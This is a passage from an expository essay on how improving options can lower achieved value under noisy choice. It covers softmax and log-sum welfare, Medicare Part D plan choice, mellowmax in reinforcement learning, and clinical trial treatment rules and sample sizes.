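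The same calculation works for the slow road, with minutes in place of money. As its travel time falls from 26 to 23 minutes, the share of drivers who take it rises from 4.7 to 18.2 percent. The area under the curve of share against travel time is 0.31 minutes per driver. This equals the fall in the log-sum cost, because the derivative of the log-sum is the choice probability.

Later economists refined Dupuit's measure. McFadden lists Small and Rosen (1981) among those who adapted the refined version to choices between separate alternatives, such as a car or a bus. Sheffi credits Williams (1977) with developing the log-sum for softmax choice as a way to evaluate transport systems. Economists can convert a change in the log-sum into money by dividing it by the value of an extra dollar to the consumer.

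According to McFadden, most of this literature does not distinguish decision utility, which determines what people choose, from experienced utility, which is what they get from the outcome. In our notation, decision utility is the score s_i. Experienced utility is also s_i if the random term is taste, but it is u_i if the random term is error. An analyst who uses the log-sum without further evidence is assuming that the random term is taste.

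McFadden examines what happens when the two kinds of utility differ. They may differ because consumers learn something about a product only after buying it, have inconsistent tastes, or fail to choose what is best for them. In one of his applications, video streaming services share customers' information without authorization, and subscribers who do not know this value the service too highly when they sign up. The number of sign-ups reflects how good the service seemed, so measuring the harm requires an estimate of what subscribers actually got.

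### Whether choices can reveal taste or error

Banzhaf (2026), in *Valuing Policy Characteristics and New Products using a Simple Linear Program*, shows that records of people's choices are not enough to determine how much of the random term is error. He starts with consumers who have stable preferences but sometimes make mistakes, and measures each mistake by the smallest adjustment to utility that would make the choice consistent. These adjustments enter the model in the same way as random tastes, so a model with only mistakes is observationally equivalent to one with only random tastes.

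The size of the random term also depends heavily on the model. Banzhaf reanalyzed a survey in which residents of the Southern Appalachian Mountains chose between programs to restore streams, forests and bird populations. In a mixed logit model, which combines the softmax formula with tastes that vary between households, the random terms averaged about $75 in absolute value. In Banzhaf's own method, they averaged only about $0.75, and 97 percent of the observations required no random term.

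The second figure is small partly because the method estimates the smallest errors that fit the choices and allows each household very flexible preferences. Even so, the comparison suggests that a large τ in a fitted softmax model may reflect the model's assumptions more than any confusion among the people choosing. If the real errors are that small, the possible fall in achieved value is also small.

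Separating taste from error requires evidence from outside the choices or an assumption about what people want. Experts can provide such evidence. *Evaluating Consumers' Choices of Medicare Part D Plans* (Keane, Ketcham and colleagues, 2019) describes work by Bronnenberg and others that used pharmacists as a benchmark for buying aspirin. Pharmacists pay extra for a brand name far less often than other people, which suggests that many of the others are making a mistake. This inference assumes that pharmacists want the same things from aspirin as everyone else, and it is harder to draw when products are complicated and nobody is obviously an expert.

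Medicare Part D is such a case. Since 2006, it has let people on Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans, buy subsidized drug coverage from private insurers. In 2009 they had an average of 50 plans available in each region. A month's supply of one Alzheimer's drug could cost $20 under one plan and $88 under another.

Earlier studies disagreed about how badly people chose. Abaluck and Gruber (2011) found that up to 70 percent of older people could have had a cheaper plan in 2006 without taking on more risk. Ketcham and others later allowed that people might see some insurers as better than others, and could classify only 20 percent of choices as clearly inferior. Much of the disagreement is about whether a preference for an insurer is taste or error, since paying more for a preferred insurer is a mistake only if the preference is unfounded.

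Keane and colleagues used a random 20 percent sample of Medicare beneficiaries who were not poor and had a separate drug plan between 2006 and 2010. The data include their drug purchases and health conditions. The researchers used a cost calculator to estimate what each person would have paid under every available plan and how variable those costs would have been.

Their model gives each person a probability of belonging to a "rational" type or one of the "confused" types. The rational type weighs a dollar of premium the same as a dollar of expected drug costs, and cares about features such as deductibles only because they affect the level and variability of costs. Confused types may weigh these differently. The model assumes that all types have the same underlying preferences, with the same range of individual tastes, so the rational type's choices show what the confused types would have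 gained by choosing well. A simulation then divides the remaining random term into preference and error.

Keane and colleagues found that the average welfare loss from poor choices was small. People with dementia or depression lost more. Simplifying the menu of plans would bring a small average benefit, helping some people and harming others.

The average loss can be small even though, as found earlier, many people could have chosen a better plan, because it depends on how much worse their plans were as well as on how many people chose a worse one. However, this result depends on the assumption that everyone shares the rational type's preferences. If some people like a low deductible because it makes budgeting easier, the model treats that preference as confusion and overstates their loss.

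Small losses also do not show that improving the weak plans would be safe, because losses are small when the weak plans are so bad that hardly anyone picks them. A test would have to track people's costs after the weak plans improve.

Some mistakes also do not follow the softmax pattern. Manski and Sheshinski (2023), in *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, consider people who choose the best option with some fixed probability and otherwise lapse, choosing without regard to quality. Achieved value is then a weighted average of the best quality and a fixed mixture of all the qualities. Neither part falls when options improve, so the paradox cannot occur.

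Suppose that 9.5 percent of the drivers in the road example have a lapse and pick a road at random. Then 4.7 percent take the slow road and the mean travel time is 20.28 minutes, as before. But when the slow road improves to 23 minutes, nobody switches, and the mean falls to 20.14. Softmax selection predicts that the share on the slow road will almost quadruple, so we could tell it apart from lapses by observing drivers' choices, although we couldn't tell taste from error that way.

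### Removing an option

A planner might try to protect people who choose badly by removing some of their options. If the random term is taste, this always harms them, because it removes a term from the log-sum. Manski and Sheshinski study the case where the random term is error. They show that if the amount of noise is the same for everyone and stays the same when an option is removed, removing a person's worst option helps them, removing their best hurts them, and removing one in between can do either.

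For a single person under softmax selection, removing an option reverses the effect of adding it, so achieved value V rises if the removed option was worth less than V and falls if it was worth more. With options worth 8, 7 and 2, V is 7.45 at τ = 2, and removing the middle option raises it to 7.72. At τ = 10, V is 6.29, and removing the middle option lowers it to 5.87. As noise increases, a person who loses the middle option becomes more likely to choose the worst option instead of the best, so removing the middle option starts to lower V at a τ of about 3.7.

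Removing an option helps people if it is worth less than V, and improving it helps them if it is worth more than V − τ. Both are true of an option worth between V − τ and V, so a planner who cannot remove such an option may still do some good by improving it.

The decision is harder when people want different things. Manski and Sheshinski give an example with three stores at positions 0.5, 1 and 1.6 along a street, and three customers at −0.5, 1 and 2. Each customer's utility is minus the square of the distance to the chosen store. The middle store is best for the customer at 1 and second best for the other two.

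With these positions, closing the middle store raises average utility if τ is between about 0.4 and 3.9. At τ = 1, it rises from −0.70 to −0.60, because the two outer customers no longer go to the middle store by mistake. When τ is below 0.4, they rarely make that mistake, so the closure mainly hurts the customer nearest the middle store. When τ is above 3.9, all three customers choose almost at random, and a random visit to the middle store gives higher average utility than one to either outer store. To decide whether to close it, a planner would have to know both the customers' preferences and the size of their errors. Manski and Sheshinski argue that planners rarely know both.

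## Valuing actions in reinforcement learning: a known defect of the softmax average

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In each state, it picks an action, receives a reward and moves to the next state. For every action it keeps an action value, an estimate of the total reward that will follow. It improves these estimates by backups, which set an action's value to its immediate reward plus γ times the value of the state it leads to. The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less.

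A backup uses a single value for the next state, even when several actions are available there. A learner that always takes the action it values most can use that action's value. But such a learner may never discover that an action it undervalues is better, so many learners choose actions by softmax instead. For them, the value of a state is the softmax-weighted average of its action values, which is V with action values in place of true qualities. The learner adds the randomness on purpose, so it reflects neither taste nor error, but as with error, the learner gets only the value of the action it takes.

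V can therefore fall when an action improves. Reinforcement learning researchers have known about this defect in another form since the 1990s, as a failure of "non-expansion".

### Why non-expansion and monotonicity are the same

Suppose two learners start with different action values. A way of valuing states is a non-expansion if the learners' state values never differ by more than the largest difference between their action values. A backup then multiplies the difference in state values by γ, so their action values get closer with every backup and end up the same, wherever they started.

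For the softmax average, non-expansion and monotonicity are equivalent. The proof needs only one fact from the first section, that raising every value by the same amount raises V by that amount.

Suppose that V is monotone and that two sets of action values differ by at most δ for each action. If we add δ to every value in the first set, each becomes at least as high as its counterpart in the second, so by monotonicity the first set's V is now at least as high as the second's. Adding δ to every value raised the first set's V by exactly δ, so it was originally at most δ below the second's. The same argument with the sets exchanged shows that the second set's V is at most δ below the first's, so V is a non-expansion.

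Now suppose that V is not monotone, so some improvement in the action values lowers it. Let δ be the largest gain that any action receives. If we instead add δ to every old value, each result differs from the corresponding improved value by at most δ. But adding δ to every value raises V by δ, while the improvement lowers it. The two resulting values of V therefore differ by more than δ, so V is not a non-expansion.

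The derivatives of V, which add up to 1, measure the expansion. If none is negative, their absolute values also add up to 1, so V cannot change by more than the largest change in an action value. If any is negative, the absolute values add up to more than 1. For two actions worth 5 and 1 with τ = 1, the derivatives are about 1.05 and −0.05, and their absolute values add up to about 1.1. Raising the better action's value by 0.1 and lowering the worse one's by 0.1 therefore raises V by about 0.11.

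Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, credit Littman's 1996 thesis with proving that the softmax average is not a non-expansion. In Littman's counterexample, at τ = 1, action values of 100 and 1 have a softmax average of 100, and values of 1 and 0 have a softmax average of 0.73. The averages differ by 99.27, although neither action's value differs by more than 99. The same numbers also show that the average is not monotonic. Adding 99 to both values in the lower pair gives 100 and 99, with an average of 99.73. Raising the second action's value from 1 to 99 while the first stays at 100 therefore lowers the average by 0.27.

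A low discount factor γ can offset the expansion. With two actions, the absolute derivatives add up to at most 1.20, so backups still bring all estimates together if γ is below 0.83, whatever the noise scale. With one strong action and 17 equal weak ones, the sum can reach 1.97, so backups are no longer guaranteed to bring the estimates together once γ is above 0.51.

### One problem with two answers

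When γ is higher, a learner's final values may depend on the values it started with. Suppose a task has one state and two actions. Staying gives a reward of 0.2 and returns the learner to the same choice, while leaving gives no reward and ends the task. With γ = 0.98, staying forever is worth 0.2/0.02, or 10.

Let τ be 1. If the learner first values the state at 1, it estimates that staying is worth 0.2 + 0.98 × 1 = 1.18. Softmax then picks staying 76 percent of the time, and the backup lowers the state's value to 0.90. Further backups lower it to 0.33. If the learner starts at 5, it stays more than 99 percent of the time, and the value climbs to 9.98. Starting values below about 2.85 fall to 0.33, and those above it rise to 9.98. Values near 2.85 change very slowly. From a value of 3, the first backup adds only 0.01.

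Both answers are consistent, because staying is worth little to a learner that will probably leave soon and a lot to one that will almost certainly stay. They can both exist only if, somewhere between them, raising the state's value by one point raises the next estimate by more than one point. Since γ is 0.98, the derivative of V with respect to the value of staying must exceed 1/0.98 there. The derivatives add up to 1, so the derivative with respect to the value of leaving must be negative.

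Improving both actions can now do far more damage than in a single choice. Suppose leaving pays 4 instead of 0, and staying pays 0.21 instead of 0.20. Staying forever is worth 10.5, so it is still much the better plan. A learner that had settled at 9.98 at first leaves by mistake only 0.25 percent of the time, but each mistake costs it about 6 points. This lowers the value of staying, which makes mistakes more likely, which lowers the value further. After many backups the state is worth 4.17, the only consistent value left. The fall of 5.8 is about twenty times the limit of 0.28τ for one choice between two candidates, because the expected losses from all later choices accumulate. (A learner stuck at 0.33 would gain from the same change.)

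Asadi and Littman published an example with two such answers, or fixed points, the first they knew of. It has two states, one of which ends the task. The discount factor is 0.98 and the inverse noise scale is 16.55, so τ is about 0.06. They ran it with SARSA, a method that updates an action's value after each step, using the reward just received and the value of the next action picked. The estimates never settled. They attribute this to the randomness of the updates, which keeps moving the estimates from one fixed point to the other.

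They built this example by hand, so they also generated 200 random problems with up to ten states and five actions. Repeated backups with the softmax average did not finish within 1,000 rounds on 8 of them, and 3 had more than one fixed point. The defect seems uncommon in small random problems, although the rate would depend on the noise scale and the discount factor.

### Mellowmax

Asadi and Littman propose replacing the softmax average with an operator they call mellowmax:

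mm = τ ln( (1/n) Σ exp(u_i/τ) )

Asadi and Littman write ω for 1/τ. Mellowmax is the log-sum minus the constant τ ln n, so its derivatives are the softmax probabilities. Asadi and Littman prove that mellowmax is a non-expansion and separately note that it never decreases when a value rises. By the argument above, either fact implies the other. On the 200 random problems, mellowmax always finished and had a single fixed point.

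The four ways of valuing a state give the following results at τ = 1 when the weaker of two actions rises in value from 1 to 4.

| Value of the state | Actions worth 5 and 1 | Actions worth 5 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest action value | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Softmax average (V) | 4.93 | 4.73 |
| Log-sum | 5.02 | 5.31 |
| Mellowmax | 4.33 | 4.62 |

Mellowmax rises where V falls, but it differs from V, the average value a softmax learner with the same τ obtains. It equals V minus τ(ln n − H), where H is the entropy of the choice, and the subtracted term is a penalty for favoring some actions over others. To find a policy (a rule for picking actions) whose average value equals mellowmax, Asadi and Littman solve numerically for a different noise scale in every state. For actions worth 5 and 1 and τ = 1, that scale is about 2.5, and the learner picks the worse action 17 percent of the time instead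 of 1.8 percent.

The resulting policy is a monotone selection rule, because its achieved value is the mellowmax value. Donahue and Raghavan's theorem on separable rules does not apply to it, because the noise scale depends on all the values together, so no action has a weight that depends only on its own value. Unlike their pairwise rule, it can come arbitrarily close to perfect choice if τ is small enough. But using it requires knowing the values and controlling the noise, which is possible for a program that adds its own randomness but not for a shopper misled by star ratings.

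Monotonicity also has a drawback at any given τ. In the original problem of staying or leaving, mellowmax at τ = 1 has a single answer, 0.24, which is even lower than the worse answer of the softmax average. The answer rises to 6.5 at τ = 0.1 and 9.7 at τ = 0.01. But in Asadi and Littman's own tests, the mellowmax policy did no worse than ordinary softmax in a simulated taxi task, and its best setting did better in a simulated moon landing.

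### Softmax backups in practice

A learner without non-expansion loses a guarantee but may still do well. Song, Parr and Carin (2019), in *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator*, tested this with a deep Q-network, a neural network that learns action values for Atari video games. The standard version uses the highest action value in its backups. They replaced that maximum with the softmax average without changing how the program picks its actions, so any difference had to come from the backup. They also tried mellowmax. The average scores over five runs were as follows.

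| Game | Highest value | Softmax average | Mellowmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q*Bert | 8,332 | 11,307 | 11,776 |
| Ms. Pacman | 2,369 | 2,857 | 2,459 |
| Crazy Climber | 90,923 | 106,422 | 99,601 |
| Breakout | 255 | 346 | 356 |
| Asterix | 197 | 8,868 | 11,204 |
| Seaquest | 4,090 | 8,067 | 6,476 |

Both alternatives outperformed taking the highest value in all six games. Song and colleagues tried three noise scales for each alternative and reported the best, which somewhat favors the alternatives over a method with no noise scale to tune, but some of the differences are very large. Neither alternative clearly outperformed the other, so mellowmax showed no visible advantage here from being a non-expansion.

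Song and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to lower estimates. Because of the optimiser's curse, the highest estimated action value is too high on average, and backups pass this excess on from state to state. In Asterix, the excess eventually made training with the highest value break down. A weighted average cannot exceed the highest value, so the softmax average offsets some of the excess. Song and colleagues prove this for the case where all actions are equally good and only the errors differ.

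Too much averaging causes underestimation. In a variant of the network that already corrects for overestimation, a τ of 1 reduced the Seaquest score from 5,695 to 272, while a τ of 0.1 raised it to 6,254. The benefit therefore comes from two errors that partly cancel, and it depends on the noise scale.

Song and colleagues also show that the values stay within a fixed distance of the best attainable ones even if they never settle. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Boltzmann Softmax Updates*, give a bound that is tighter in most cases, τ ln n/(1 − γ). It accumulates τ ln n, the simple limit on the expected loss from a single choice, over all future choices. Replacing τ ln n with the Lambert limit lowers the bound for two actions and γ = 0.98 from 34.7τ to 13.9τ. But even the lower bound does not rule out the bad answer of 0.33 in a problem where the best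 plan is worth 10.

Pan and colleagues remove the problem by reducing τ as learning proceeds. Each backup multiplies the old error by γ and adds at most τ ln n. If τ shrinks to zero, the new errors vanish and the old ones fade, so the values converge to the best attainable ones, even though monotonicity may fail along the way. Their version of the deep Q-network substantially outperformed the standard one in 40 of 49 Atari games. The method suits a learner that can eventually stop choosing at random, since the values it converges to are wrong for a learner whose choices will stay noisy.

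### An axiomatic case for softmax

Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, defends softmax selection from axioms but rejects the softmax average as the value of a state. One axiom, monotonicity, requires that improving an action never lower the value of the state. Another requires the odds between two actions to depend only on the difference in their values. A third requires the probability of picking an action to depend only on how much value the learner would lose if that action were removed. Together with standard assumptions about expected utility, and given at least three actions, these axioms imply softmax selection and make the value of a state the log-sum.

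The softmax average fails monotonicity and also the third axiom, that the loss in value from removing an action determines its probability. If all actions are equally good, removing one leaves the average unchanged, whether there are two actions, each picked half the time, or ten, each picked a tenth of the time. Mellowmax fails the axiom for the same reason, while the log-sum satisfies it. Pitis shows that the axiom can also be replaced by requiring that the derivatives of the value equal the choice probabilities. Economists derive this equality as a theorem when the random term represents taste.

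The log-sum exceeds V by τH. Pitis interprets this difference as a premium for being able to choose: a learner that makes its own random choice could still pick a different action, which it could not do if a lottery picked for it. He acknowledges that he assumes choice is valuable and that the axioms do not explain why. Someone who counts only the rewards received has no reason to add the premium.

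For that person, log-sum backups solve the problem of convergence, because the log-sum is a non-expansion, but the reward from a single choice can still fall. Over many steps, though, the log-sum can help. In the stay-or-leave problem, a learner that uses log-sum backups at τ = 1 earns 9.98 on average before both actions improve and 10.07 afterwards, while the learner that uses the softmax average drops to 4.17. The log-sum overstates the value of staying, which keeps the learner from leaving too often.

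## Choosing a treatment from a trial: how the shape of the error matters

A clinical trial of two treatments gives each one to a group of patients and compares the average outcomes. Suppose doctors then give every later patient the treatment with the better average, a policy statisticians call the empirical success rule. Each average is a proxy score for the treatment's true quality, which is the average outcome it would produce in all the patients who might receive it. The error in the score comes from chance in which patients took part.

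The error in an average over many patients is close to normal, so the softmax formula applies only approximately. With two treatments and almost any error, achieved value can still fall when both treatments improve. The shape of the error mainly affects how large the fall can be.

### Normal errors

Doctors adopt the worse treatment if its error exceeds the better treatment's error by more than the gap Δ. Call this difference in errors D and its standard deviation σ_D. For a normal D with mean zero, Kawato and Sakaguchi (2026), in *How Much to Experiment?*, give the probability of adopting the worse treatment as Φ(−Δ/σ_D), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The expected loss is therefore

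Δ Φ(−Δ/σ_D)

The loss is largest, at 0.170σ_D, when the gap is 0.752σ_D. At that gap, doctors adopt the better treatment 77 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent at the worst gap under softmax selection.

If individual outcomes have a standard deviation of σ and n patients receive each treatment, σ_D is σ√(2/n). For example, if σ is 10 points on a health scale, a trial with 50 patients per treatment has a σ_D of 2 points.

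Suppose the two treatments in this trial are worth 10 and 4. The gap is three times σ_D, so doctors adopt the worse treatment only 0.13 percent of the time, and V is 9.99. If the manufacturers had improved both treatments before the trial, to 10.1 and 8.5, doctors would adopt the worse one 21 percent of the time, and V would be 9.76. The fall of 0.23 is about two thirds of the largest possible fall, 0.34.

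Narrowing the gap between the treatments by one point adds at most 0.129 points to the expected loss, so V can fall only if the weak treatment gains nearly nine times as much as the strong one. Under softmax selection, it must gain eleven times as much.

### Any error with a finite mean

The result does not depend on the normal curve. Suppose only that D has the same distribution whatever the treatments are worth, that its mean is finite, and that it sometimes reverses the order, so that D exceeds some positive gap Δ₀ with a probability above zero. The expected loss is

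L(Δ) = Δ P(D > Δ)

The loss is zero when the gap is zero, because the treatments are equally good, and positive at Δ₀. If the mean of D is finite, the loss returns to zero as the gap grows without limit. L(Δ) is smaller than the contribution to that mean from cases in which D exceeds Δ, because Δ is smaller than D in all of them. As Δ grows, this contribution shrinks to zero, and so does L(Δ).

The loss must therefore be smaller at some wider gap, Δ₁, than at Δ₀. If the strong treatment stays the same and the weak one improves from Δ₁ behind to Δ₀ behind, V falls by L(Δ₀) − L(Δ₁). V still falls if the strong treatment also improves by less than this amount, provided the weak one still ends Δ₀ behind.

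The argument works only if the quality scale is long enough to allow a gap of Δ₁. On a shorter scale, improvements may be harmless, as they are under softmax selection with enough noise.

The following table compares four distributions of D with mean zero and the same standard deviation.

| Distribution of D | Worst gap | Chance of picking the better candidate | Largest expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
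| Uniform (all values in a range equally likely) | 0.87σ_D | 75% | 0.217σ_D |
| Normal | 0.75σ_D | 77% | 0.170σ_D |
| Logistic (softmax selection) | 0.70σ_D | 78% | 0.154σ_D |
| Laplace (sharper peak, longer tails) | 0.71σ_D | 82% | 0.130σ_D |

The largest expected loss differs by less than a factor of two between these shapes, and it is at most σ_D/2 for any D with mean zero. By Cantelli's inequality, such a D exceeds Δ with probability at most σ_D²/(σ_D² + Δ²), and multiplying this by Δ gives at most σ_D/2. The loss comes close to this limit if D is σ_D or −σ_D with equal probability and the gap is just under σ_D, because the selector then picks at random between two candidates almost σ_D apart.

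### Errors without a mean

The Cauchy distribution looks like a bell curve, but very large values are so common that it has no mean. If D is Cauchy with scale c, half of its values lie between −c and c, and the expected loss is

(Δ/π) arctan(c/Δ)

This loss rises steadily with the gap and levels off at c/π, or about 0.32c. Narrowing the gap therefore always reduces the loss, and improving either treatment raises V. With c = 2, treatments worth 10 and 4 give a V of 9.39, because doctors adopt the worse one 10 percent of the time despite the wide gap. Improving the treatments to 10.1 and 8.5, which lowered V under normal errors, raises it here to 9.64.

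*Precision May Harm* (Horan, Manzini and Mariotti, 2018) describes the stable distributions, a family with a parameter α that is 2 for the normal and 1 for the Cauchy. The difference between two independent errors with the same α also has that α. If α is above 1, D has a finite mean, so V can fall. If the errors are symmetric and α is below 1, D is a mixture of Cauchy distributions with different scales. The loss rises with the gap for each of these Cauchy distributions, so it also rises for the mixture. Among symmetric stable distributions, the boundary is therefore exactly at the Cauchy.

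Outside the family, improving every candidate can lower V even when D has no mean. If D is normal 99 percent of the time and Cauchy otherwise, it has no mean, but V falls from 9.99 to 9.76 in the example. Donahue and Raghavan's monotone pairwise rule, however, makes mistakes exactly as often as a certain D without a mean would.

Errors in a medical trial are unlikely to follow a Cauchy distribution. Most outcomes, such as survival or a score out of 100, have natural limits, and the average of outcomes within fixed limits always has a mean, unlike a Cauchy variable.

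### Shared errors and fixed biases

Errors shared by both groups cancel, as when a mild winter helps all the patients in a trial recover faster than usual. Partly shared errors reduce σ_D. If the errors in the two averages have a correlation of 0.75 instead of zero, σ_D drops from 2 to 1. The largest possible fall then halves to 0.17, and the improvement from 10 and 4 to 10.1 and 8.5 raises V from 10.00 to 10.01. Matching similar patients across the groups reduces σ_D in this way.

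A fixed bias towards the weaker treatment makes the fall in V larger. Suppose patients know which treatment they are taking and report outcomes 2 points too high on the weaker one. With σ_D = 2, V is 9.86 when the treatments are worth 10 and 4, and drops to 9.17 when they improve to 10.1 and 8.5. This fall is three times as large as without the bias. The largest expected loss also triples, from 0.34 to 1.01. A bias of 2 points towards the better treatment would cut the largest expected loss to 0.07, but nobody knows before the trial which treatment is better.

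Medical practice often favors the old treatment on purpose. Under a one-sided hypothesis test at the 5 percent level, doctors adopt a new treatment only if its average is at least 1.645σ_D ahead. This protects patients against inferior new treatments, reducing the largest expected loss from adopting one to 0.008σ_D. But when the new treatment is better, the test biases the choice towards the weaker one by 1.645σ_D, and the largest expected loss is 0.837σ_D. *Choosing sample size in randomized experiments* (Tetenov, 2017) likewise puts the largest loss under such a test at about five times that of adopting the treatment with the better average. With σ_D = 2, V is 9.47 under the test if the new treatment is worth 10 and the old one 4. If they improve to 10.1 and 8.5, V falls to 8.82.

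A trial's estimate may be biased, for instance because its patients differ from those doctors will treat, and often researchers can only say that the bias is at most k in either direction. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) reports earlier results by Stoye and Yata for this case. If k is at most about 1.25 times the standard deviation of the estimated difference, no rule has a smaller worst-case loss than adopting the treatment that looks better. If k is larger, it is safer to split patients between the treatments, in proportions that depend on the trial's result.

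### Scores that miss improvements or exaggerate them

So far, each point of true quality has added one point to the score. A trial that measures only blood pressure may not work like this, since a drug can also become better by causing fewer side effects. Suppose that improving candidate i by one point raises its score by b points on average. Under softmax selection, its probability then grows b times as fast, and the derivative becomes

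dV/du_i = p_i (1 + b(u_i − V)/τ)

A small improvement therefore does harm exactly when

u_i < V − τ/b

If b is 2, improving a candidate does harm when the candidate trails V by more than half the noise scale. If b is one half, the candidate has to trail by more than twice the noise scale. If b is zero, improvement never does harm. For example, if the weaker drug's side effects become milder but the trial does not record them, the choice of treatment is unchanged and the patients who receive that drug are better off.

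Improvements are most dangerous when the score exaggerates them. Suppose the better drug improves from 10 to 10.1 and its score rises by the same amount. The worse drug improves from 4 to 5, but its effect on blood pressure raises its score by 4.5 points. With normal errors and σ_D = 2, doctors adopt the worse drug 21 percent of the time, as in the original example, but each mistake now means adopting a drug that is 5.1 points worse. V falls by 0.97, from 9.99 to 9.02. This is far above the limit of 0.34, which applies only if scores rise one for one with quality.

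### Coarse scores

A score may also be too coarse to show small differences. Horan, Manzini and Mariotti study this, but they ask whether someone who can make finer distinctions between the same options chooses better. In their example, a referee compares two papers on a scale from 1 to 5. Paper A is worth 5, but the referee misreads it as 2 with probability 0.1. Paper B is worth 3, and the referee always reads it correctly.

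A referee who notices every difference wrongly ranks B above A 10 percent of the time. A coarser referee makes the same misreadings but cannot distinguish values one unit apart. He never ranks B higher, because when he misreads A as 2 he considers the papers equal. If an editor publishes the higher-ranked paper and tosses a coin to break ties, V is 4.9 with the coarse referee but only 4.8 with the precise one, so the extra precision lowers V.

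The same example can show what happens when paper B improves.

| True quality of B | V with the precise referee | V with the coarse referee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 4.80 |
| 2 | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| 3 | 4.80 | 4.90 |
| 4 | 4.90 | 4.45 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

With the precise referee, V falls as B improves from 1 to 3, because B then outscores A when the referee misreads A. With the coarse referee, V rises at first, then drops by 0.45 when B improves from 3 to 4. At 4, B is so close to A that the referee can't tell them apart even when he reads both correctly, so the editor usually has to toss a coin.

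Coarseness alone can cause this second kind of fall. If the referee never misread anything but could not distinguish neighboring values, V would be 5 with B at 3 and 4.5 with B at 4. The expected loss is half the gap when the gap is no larger than the referee's threshold, and zero when it is larger. A D that takes only two values, equally far above and below zero, gives the same pattern and comes closest of any D to the general limit of σ_D/2.

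Horan and colleagues find that finer distinctions cannot make mistakes more frequent if the errors are independent and single-peaked, and either follow the same distribution or are symmetric. This covers normal errors and the Gumbel errors behind softmax selection. If the random term represents taste, finer distinctions never lower expected utility, whatever the term's distribution. They suggest that their results may matter for physicians, who often receive evidence as a few certainty ratings. A physician who acts on small differences between trial results may recommend the wrong treatment more often than a less confident one.

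### Using the worst gap to choose a trial's size

Statisticians have long had to choose how many patients a trial needs without knowing the gap between the treatments. Bechhofer (1954), in *A Single-Sample Multiple Decision Procedure for Ranking Means of Normal Populations*, proposed choosing the number that gives a desired probability of ranking the candidates correctly when their means differ by specified amounts. On the health scale above, for example, a 95 percent probability of correctly ranking two treatments that are 2 points apart requires 136 patients for each. Bechhofer based his calculations on the "least favorable configuration", the arrangement of means that makes a correct ranking hardest. Fabian (1962), in *On Multiple Decision Methods for Ranking Population Means*, concluded that this concept does not always fit the practical problem.

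The probability of correct ranking counts large and small mistakes equally. With σ_D = 2, narrowing the gap from 1 to 0.5 reduces the chance of a correct choice from 69 to 60 percent, but it reduces the expected loss from 0.31 to 0.20. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (Chambers, Masatlioglu and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about experiments on decision-making. It shows that people's choices can become less random while their expected payoff falls, because randomness does not measure how much is lost with each mistake.

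Statisticians who instead use expected loss call it regret. They calculate each rule's largest regret over all possible states of the world and prefer the rule with the smallest maximum (minimax regret). *Minimax regret treatment choice with finite samples* (Stoye, 2009) calculates such rules exactly for two treatments. In many cases they nearly match the rule of adopting the treatment with the better average, but they differ from it considerably in small samples and under certain trial designs.

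Manski and Tetenov (2015), in *Clinical trial design enabling ε-optimal treatment rules*, used maximum regret to choose a trial's sample size. The planner sets an acceptable expected loss, ε, and makes the trial large enough that the expected loss cannot exceed ε, whatever the gap between the treatments. They calculated the following numbers of patients per treatment for trials in which each patient's outcome is success or failure and a treatment's quality is its success rate.

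| Acceptable loss ε | Adopting the better average | Using a 5 percent test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 145 | 3,488 |
| 0.03 | 17 | 382 |
| 0.05 | 6 | 138 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 33 |
| 0.15 | 1 | 16 |

The normal formula gives almost the same results. For success rates near one half, σ_D is √(0.5/n), so the largest loss from adopting the treatment with the better average is about 0.12/√n, which is 0.01 for 145 patients per treatment. The test needs about 24 times as many patients because its largest loss is about five times as large, and the loss is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of patients.

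If a trial has one patient per treatment and doctors toss a coin when both treatments succeed or both fail, they adopt the better treatment with probability (1 + Δ)/2. The expected loss is Δ(1 − Δ)/2, which is at most 0.125. Improving a treatment can still lower V. If one treatment always works and the other never does, V is 1, but if the second improves until it works half the time, V falls to 0.875.

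Improving the treatments can lower V by at most the expected loss after the change, so the acceptable loss also limits this harm. In a trial with 145 patients per treatment, improvements can therefore lower the success rate that doctors achieve by at most one percentage point.

The usual method of choosing sample size gives no such direct guarantee. Researchers name a difference they want to detect and make the trial large enough to detect it with, say, 80 percent probability. For a difference of 0.10 in success rates and a test at the 5 percent level, this takes 309 patients per treatment. The expected loss at that difference is about 0.02, but Manski and Tetenov found that the largest expected loss is 0.034 and tends to occur at a smaller difference, where the test misses the better treatment more often. If doctors instead chose the treatment with the better average in the same trial, the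 largest expected loss would be about 0.007.

The method also works for more than two treatments. Manski and Tetenov discuss a trial of seven hypertension drugs in which the researchers considered a difference of 0.15 in success rates clinically important. With ε set to that value, 81 patients per drug are enough, while the actual trial had 178 to 188. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) repeats the general conclusion that trials designed for near-optimal choice can be much smaller than conventional ones.

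These savings depend on what the planner counts as a loss. The calculation gives equal weight to adopting a bad new treatment and rejecting a good one if the gap is the same, so a regulator who considers the first mistake worse would want a different rule or a larger trial. It also averages outcomes over patients. *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples* (Guggenberger, Mehta and Pavlov, 2026) instead considers a planner who cares about a quantile of outcomes, such as the median. It shows that for a trial with a fixed number of patients in each group, every rule is optimal by the minimax-regret criterion, including rules that ignore the data.

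Enrolling more patients also cannot make up for leaving part of the population out of a trial. If a share κ of future patients would not have qualified for the trial and might respond quite differently, Manski and Tetenov's upper limit on the loss in success rates rises by κ. With κ = 0.05, the limit cannot fall below 0.05, however large the trial, unless the planner knows something about how the excluded patients respond.

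Improving the weaker treatment also helps the patients in the trial, because half of them receive it whatever the result. In the example with 50 patients per treatment, raising the treatments' values from 10 and 4 to 10.1 and 8.5 gives the trial's patients 230 points in total. Each later patient loses 0.23 points on average, so the combined total falls only if doctors treat more than about 1,000 patients after the trial.

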